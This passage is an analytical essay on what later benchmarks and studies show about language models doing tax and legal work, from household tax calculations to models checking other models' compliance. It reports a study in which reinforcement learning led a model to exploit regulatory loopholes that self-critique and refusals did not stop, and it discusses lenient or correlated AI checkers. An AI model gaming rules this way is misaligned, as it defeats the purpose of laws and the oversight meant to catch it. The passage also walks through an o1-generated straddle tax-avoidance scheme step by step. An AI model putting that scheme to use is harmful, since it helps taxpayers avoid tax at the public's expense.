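The best model, DeepSeek-R1, earned 39 percent, but it dates from January 2025, so its score is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The more lasting result is that scores rose with model size without a sudden jump. Five versions of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, scored 5, 12, 12, 18 and 19 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues would predict this pattern, since the models belong to one family and the scoring gives partial credit. A threshold could still lie above 72 billion parameters. Wind and colleagues also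 trained their own 28-billion-parameter model on German tax law, and it scored 28 percent, well ahead of the largest Qwen model.

Newer models calculate American taxes very well. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests models on 18 tax and benefit amounts for each of 100 households and compares their answers with the output of PolicyEngine's own software. In the snapshot of 30 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol led 46 models with 95.0 percent exact matches. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 93.7 percent. GPT-5.5, from April, had 88.2 percent.

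This is a remarkable result, but a household needs all 18 of its amounts to be right. If errors were independent, a model that was 95 percent accurate on each amount would get all 18 right for only about 40 percent of households (0.95^18). The real share is probably higher, because mistakes tend to cluster in difficult households. The software is also a stand-in for the law, so comparing the model's answers with it would miss any error the two share.

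Newer releases do not always score higher on PolicyBench. GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol but scored only 90.6 percent. Scores also depend on the test conditions. Most models had to submit their answers through a fixed form, which switched off extended reasoning in some Claude models. When PolicyEngine let Claude Opus 5 reason first, its score rose from 84 to 90 percent, a gain about as large as the gap between GPT-5.5 and the leader.

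### Open-ended tax work

Models do far worse when they have to work out for themselves what a client needs. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives AI agents 50 assignments written by tax experts, with a median of 30 files each. The files include old returns, contracts, emails and a photograph of a handwritten receipt. The agents must produce tax returns, supporting calculations or advice. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate in October 2026, at 10.8 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 9.2 percent. On PolicyBench, the same two models had matched over 90 percent of the amounts.

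The gap is partly due to scoring, because an agent passes an assignment only if it meets at least 95 percent of the criteria. If an assignment had 20 criteria and an agent had an independent 82 percent chance of meeting each one, it would pass only about one time in ten. Surge AI sells training data and expert labour to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models still have much to learn.

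Still, one of its examples shows a real weakness. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether she should sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Both dates qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, because she will have lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. But if the sale is delayed past August 2027, she could lose the tax break. Anthropic's Opus included this warning in all five attempts, while OpenAI's Astra never did. The 2023 exams could not have revealed such an omission, because every question stated what the model had to determine.

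## Legal services, flaws in the law and AI oversight since the study

Nay and colleagues thought that models with legal ability could make legal services cheaper, find flaws in the law and help keep AI systems within it. They softened some of these claims in the 2024 version of their paper. Besides changing "will" to "could", they wrote that models "might potentially" help with work such as contract analysis, instead of the preprint's "can". But they limited only the claim about legal practice to areas similar to tax law, and not the claim about governing AI, even though that claim is the furthest removed from multiple-choice tax questions.

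### Cheaper advice

If a model writes the first draft and a lawyer checks it, the lawyer could get through more work, and people who cannot afford a lawyer today might be able to. Models could also inform people who have no lawyer. Nay and colleagues suggest that policymakers might then have to reconsider the rules on unauthorised practice of law, which bar people without a licence from giving legal advice.

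The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has so far applied existing rules to the use of AI in federal tax practice. In June 2026, its Office of Professional Responsibility, which can discipline tax practitioners, issued guidelines on generative AI. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*, the main message was that AI should support professional judgement and that a qualified person must make the final decision. The National Law Review describes the guidelines as explaining how existing duties apply to attorneys, accountants and other licensed practitioners who use AI. Several state bars had already issued similar guidelines for lawyers.

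The IRS guidelines also call on firms to pass their savings from AI on to clients, according to *IRS rolls out AI guidelines for tax pros* (Gaetano, 2026). Doing so would make advice cheaper, as Nay and colleagues hoped, but the IRS's request is not evidence that fees have fallen.

None of this helps a taxpayer who asks a chatbot and then files alone. Farris (2026), in *AI is creating a new class of tax liability*, describes accountants "actively dismantling AI-generated fiction" before it gets their clients audited. The article is an opinion piece in a trade magazine whose readers compete with chatbots, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

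The IRS told employees not to make binding determinations with generative AI or enter sensitive taxpayer data into it, according to TaxProf Blog's *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026) reports that the agency uses AI in hundreds of ways and has not assessed the risks of some of them.

### A conflict in section 121

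Nay and colleagues also wanted governments, citizens and researchers to use models to find outdated laws, gaps and contradictions. Section 121 of the tax code, the tax break that Anna risked losing on her condo, contains a known contradiction. A single seller can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax, and a married couple filing jointly up to $500,000. If they have to sell before completing the required two years, for instance because of a new job, the statute multiplies the limit by the fraction of that period they completed.

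Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, use the example of a husband who has owned and lived in his house since 1996. His wife moves in when they marry in January 1999, and he sells a year later because her place of work changes. He has completed the two years, but she has completed only half. The statute tells them to reduce one of two dollar limits, "whichever is applicable", and leaves open which one that is:

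- **Separate limits:** $250,000 for him and half of $250,000 for her, so $375,000.
- **Joint limit:** half of $500,000, so $250,000.

On a gain of $400,000, the couple would pay tax on $25,000 with separate limits and on $150,000 with a joint limit. If one spouse qualifies fully and the other has completed *m* of the 24 months, the two readings differ by

$250,000 × (1 − m/24).

The conflict therefore shrinks every month and disappears after two years. The joint figure of $250,000 comes from applying the wife's shorter period to both spouses, but the statute does not specify how to combine their periods. If the husband's longer period applied to both, the joint limit would be the full $500,000, and the two readings would still conflict. Of the three methods the researchers tested, only averaging the spouses' periods removes the conflict, because 18/24 of $500,000 is also $375,000.

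The researchers gave GPT-4o the text of section 121 and asked about it in three ways. When asked to look for inconsistencies in general, it missed this one. When told that two of the rules sometimes gave different outcomes, it picked the wrong pair. It succeeded only when the researchers quoted "whichever is applicable" in the prompt and called the phrase a possible inconsistency. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

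Yadamsuren and colleagues then used models to help translate the section into Prolog, the logic language that the SARA researchers had used. Their early program contained only one of the two readings, so it could not have found the conflict. GPT-5 identified the omission by comparing the program with code that Sarah Lawsky, a co-author of the tax study, had already published. Once both readings were included, the program reliably showed where they diverge. This is useful, but Lawsky had already discovered the conflict itself.

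Lawsky (2026), in *Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages*, established the contradiction partly with an automated theorem prover, a program that checks logical claims. In standard logic, a single contradiction lets you prove anything, so a programmer who turns the statute into code has to choose one reading. Lawsky argues that Congress, the courts and government agencies should make that choice. In this case the Treasury already has, by adding up the spouses' separate limits. Marks (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, points out that few people would have standing to challenge this in court, because it usually favours taxpayers. Where no official has decided, Lawsky wants the code to flag the problem.

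### A tax strategy from o1

Some flaws in the law are worth a lot of money to whoever finds them. In *New Book*, Schneier compares tax loopholes to software vulnerabilities, and tax avoidance strategies to the exploits that hackers write.

In their 2025 paper on tax abuse, Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested whether models could write such exploits. They collected 36 known strategies, mostly from a public IRS list, and a tax expert needed at least nine hours to reconstruct and verify each one. They then gave OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 the relevant law, the starting facts and the goals, but none of the steps. The expert graded the results from 0 to 3, giving the top grade to 11 of o1-preview's 36 strategies and 7 of Claude's.

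One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which passes its gains and losses on to its participants, and a straddle, a pair of positions in which one side gains what the other loses. With invented figures, it works like this:

1. The taxpayer owns 90 percent of a fund that holds a straddle, with a $100 loss on one side and a $100 gain on the other.
2. The fund closes the losing side, and the taxpayer reports $90 of the loss.
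3. The other participants put in money until the taxpayer's share is only 10 percent.
4. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning side, and the taxpayer reports $10 of the gain.

The taxpayer now has a net loss of $80 to set against other income, although the straddle broke even. Congress has restricted the tax benefits of straddles, but closing both sides in the same year gets around the restriction.

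The expert gave this strategy a 3, meaning it works under the legal texts in the prompt. But the researchers called it "probably a loser in court" in an article quoted by TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*. Such a strategy can still attract taxpayers because they may avoid penalties if they disclose it and it has a "reasonable basis" in the law, and they can hope that nobody audits them.

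The IRS could use the same answer to close the loophole before anyone exploits it. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave IRS researchers all 36 strategies and published only five, partly to keep the rest from people who want to help taxpayers avoid tax. This probably does little to stop them, since anyone can give a model the public tax code and a goal. A tax avoider also needs only one plan that looks defensible, while the IRS has to sort through all of them. But when the government closes a loophole, it closes it for everyone. Lawsky (2024) wants the government to learn to translate law into code and publish the results, so that the skill does not stay in private hands.

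### Law Informs Code

Nay's larger ambition was to use law to guide AI systems. Developers cannot write a rule for every situation a system may face, and legislators have the same problem with people. One way the law handles this is through open standards, such as a trustee's fiduciary duty to act in the beneficiary's interest, even in situations nobody foresaw. Courts and legislatures have worked out over time what this duty requires. Nay proposes that AI systems learn such standards, and with them the spirit of the law, so that they make reasonable choices in new situations. He also sees law as a record of what a society wants, because it is made through a democratic process.

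Shortly before the tax study, Nay tested whether language models could predict when someone had violated a fiduciary duty, and reported that they had an early ability to do so. He and his co-authors thought this ability could make it safer to let an AI system act on a person's behalf.

According to the tax study, a model with this kind of legal ability could "self-police", checking its own conduct against the law, or it could check another model's conduct. Nay has a commercial interest in the idea through his company, Norm Ai.

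### Obeying the letter of the law

The tax exams and the fiduciary test measured whether models could apply the law to other people's conduct. A model that does this well may still not follow the law in its own conduct, or may follow its wording but not its purpose.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied the second possibility in 72 simulated settings. For 32 of them, they took real regulations whose loopholes authorities had later closed, and removed the fixes. They then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring answers. They gave the model the rules and told it how its plans would be scored, but did not ask it to look for loopholes. After each round, the system added a rule against any loophole that had worked, and plans that broke these added rules earned no reward.

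After training, the model rediscovered 61 percent of the historical loopholes. The same model found 54 percent without any training when given as many attempts, so it already had most of this ability before training. It may also have read about some of the loopholes before, since they came from news reports, forums and policy documents.

The results suggest that models police themselves poorly. Self-critique often closed only shallow loopholes and left the underlying weakness in place. Built-in refusals also helped little, because the models mostly refused openly harmful requests, and a request to maximise a score looks harmless. Checking a plan for rule violations can also miss the problem, because a plan can exploit a loophole without breaking any rule.

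Nay could fairly reply that his proposal is about the spirit of the law, while Liu and colleagues rewarded only the score and ignored the purpose of the rules. Rewarding respect for that purpose might produce a better-behaved model. But someone would then have to judge thousands of plans by their purpose, and in practice that judge would probably be another model.

### One model checking another

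GPT-4 graded the 2023 tax exams almost without error, but it had the correct answers to compare against, which a model checking whether another system is acting lawfully does not have.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues' study gives some idea of how much harder this is. They replaced one step in each of their 36 tax strategies so that the strategy would certainly fail, then asked four models whether it was still viable, meaning legally arguable. An expert would have rejected all 36. They also had the models grade strategies written by other models and compared the grades with the expert's using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two graders rank everything in the same order and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

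| Model | Broken strategies called viable (of 36) | Agreement with the expert (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 14 | 0.48 |
| Claude 4 | 20 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31 | not stated |

When the researchers asked the stricter question of whether the broken strategies were correct, the first three models approved none of them, because the researchers had kept rewriting the broken steps until that was the result.

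In an earlier check, o1 had reached a ρ of 0.89 when it graded single steps. Blair-Stanek and colleagues think this was an easier task because a step is shorter than a whole strategy. Being able to compare each step with the right one probably also helped o1.

When the models made mistakes, they tended to be too lenient. Claude 4 never gave the lowest grade, and it graded half of the strategies more generously than the expert did. A compliance checker that made the same mistakes would let violations through. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Later ones may be stricter, but a developer would need to test that before relying on them.

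A checker may also make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose an AI system breaks the law in 10 percent of its actions, and the checker typically misses 10 percent of violations. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent of the system's actions will be undetected violations (0.10 × 0.10). But if both models learned the same misreading of a statute, the checker will approve the violations that the misreading caused, and the figure could be as high as 10 percent. Using a checker from a different developer should help, though less if both companies trained their models on much the same text.

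### Rules without a definite answer

The tax study used questions with one right answer, but a trustee's duty or a requirement to act "reasonably" often leaves room for disagreement. The fiduciary test came closer to this problem. However, the later tests that best match Nay's idea of a checker concern the European Union's AI Act.

*AIReg-Bench* (2025) was the first open benchmark of how well models can assess compliance with the Act. The researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts from the technical documentation of fictional AI systems. Legal experts then marked whether, and how, each system violated particular articles. The researchers tested whether leading models could reproduce the experts' labels.

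This is much closer to real compliance work than a multiple-choice exam is. But agreement with the experts is only as meaningful as their judgement, and where the law is vague, other experts might have chosen differently. The test also covers only documents. Providers write their own documentation, so a checker that reads nothing else could approve a system that behaves quite differently in use. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) reports on a contest in answering questions about the Act, which is even further from observing what an AI system does.

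Human judges also disagree about reasonableness, and society relies on them anyway, as a defender of Law Informs Code could point out. But people can appeal against a judge's decision, and judges have to give reasons in public. An automated checker would need similar safeguards for cases in which it is unsure or wrong.

### When the law is unjust or too slow

Even a model that followed the law perfectly would reproduce the law's faults. Laws have permitted slavery and required racial segregation. Nay answers that democratic lawmaking can correct such mistakes over time. This is somewhat reassuring in a working democracy, but much less so under a dictatorship. Where the law doesn't address an issue, as is often the case with new technology, a model needs another standard for what is right.

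The essay *Can we rely on law* warns that legal systems close loopholes slowly, and that the delay "might be fatal" if AI develops fast enough. Its author is still optimistic, provided that legal institutions prepare. The simulations by Liu and colleagues suggest that closing loopholes quickly would not be enough on its own. The system closed successful loopholes after every round, but the model kept finding subtler ones.

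But the same search could help lawmakers. Liu and colleagues found that the loopholes their model identified pointed to useful fixes, including some reforms already proposed but not yet adopted. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, recalls that Microsoft began using a model checker, a tool based on mathematical logic, to catch faulty device drivers before releasing them. Legislators could similarly have AI models search a bill for loopholes before voting on it. Marks suggests using Lawsky's methods at this stage, but warns that they would be harder to apply to amendments, because the drafters would also need a coded version of the law they are amending.
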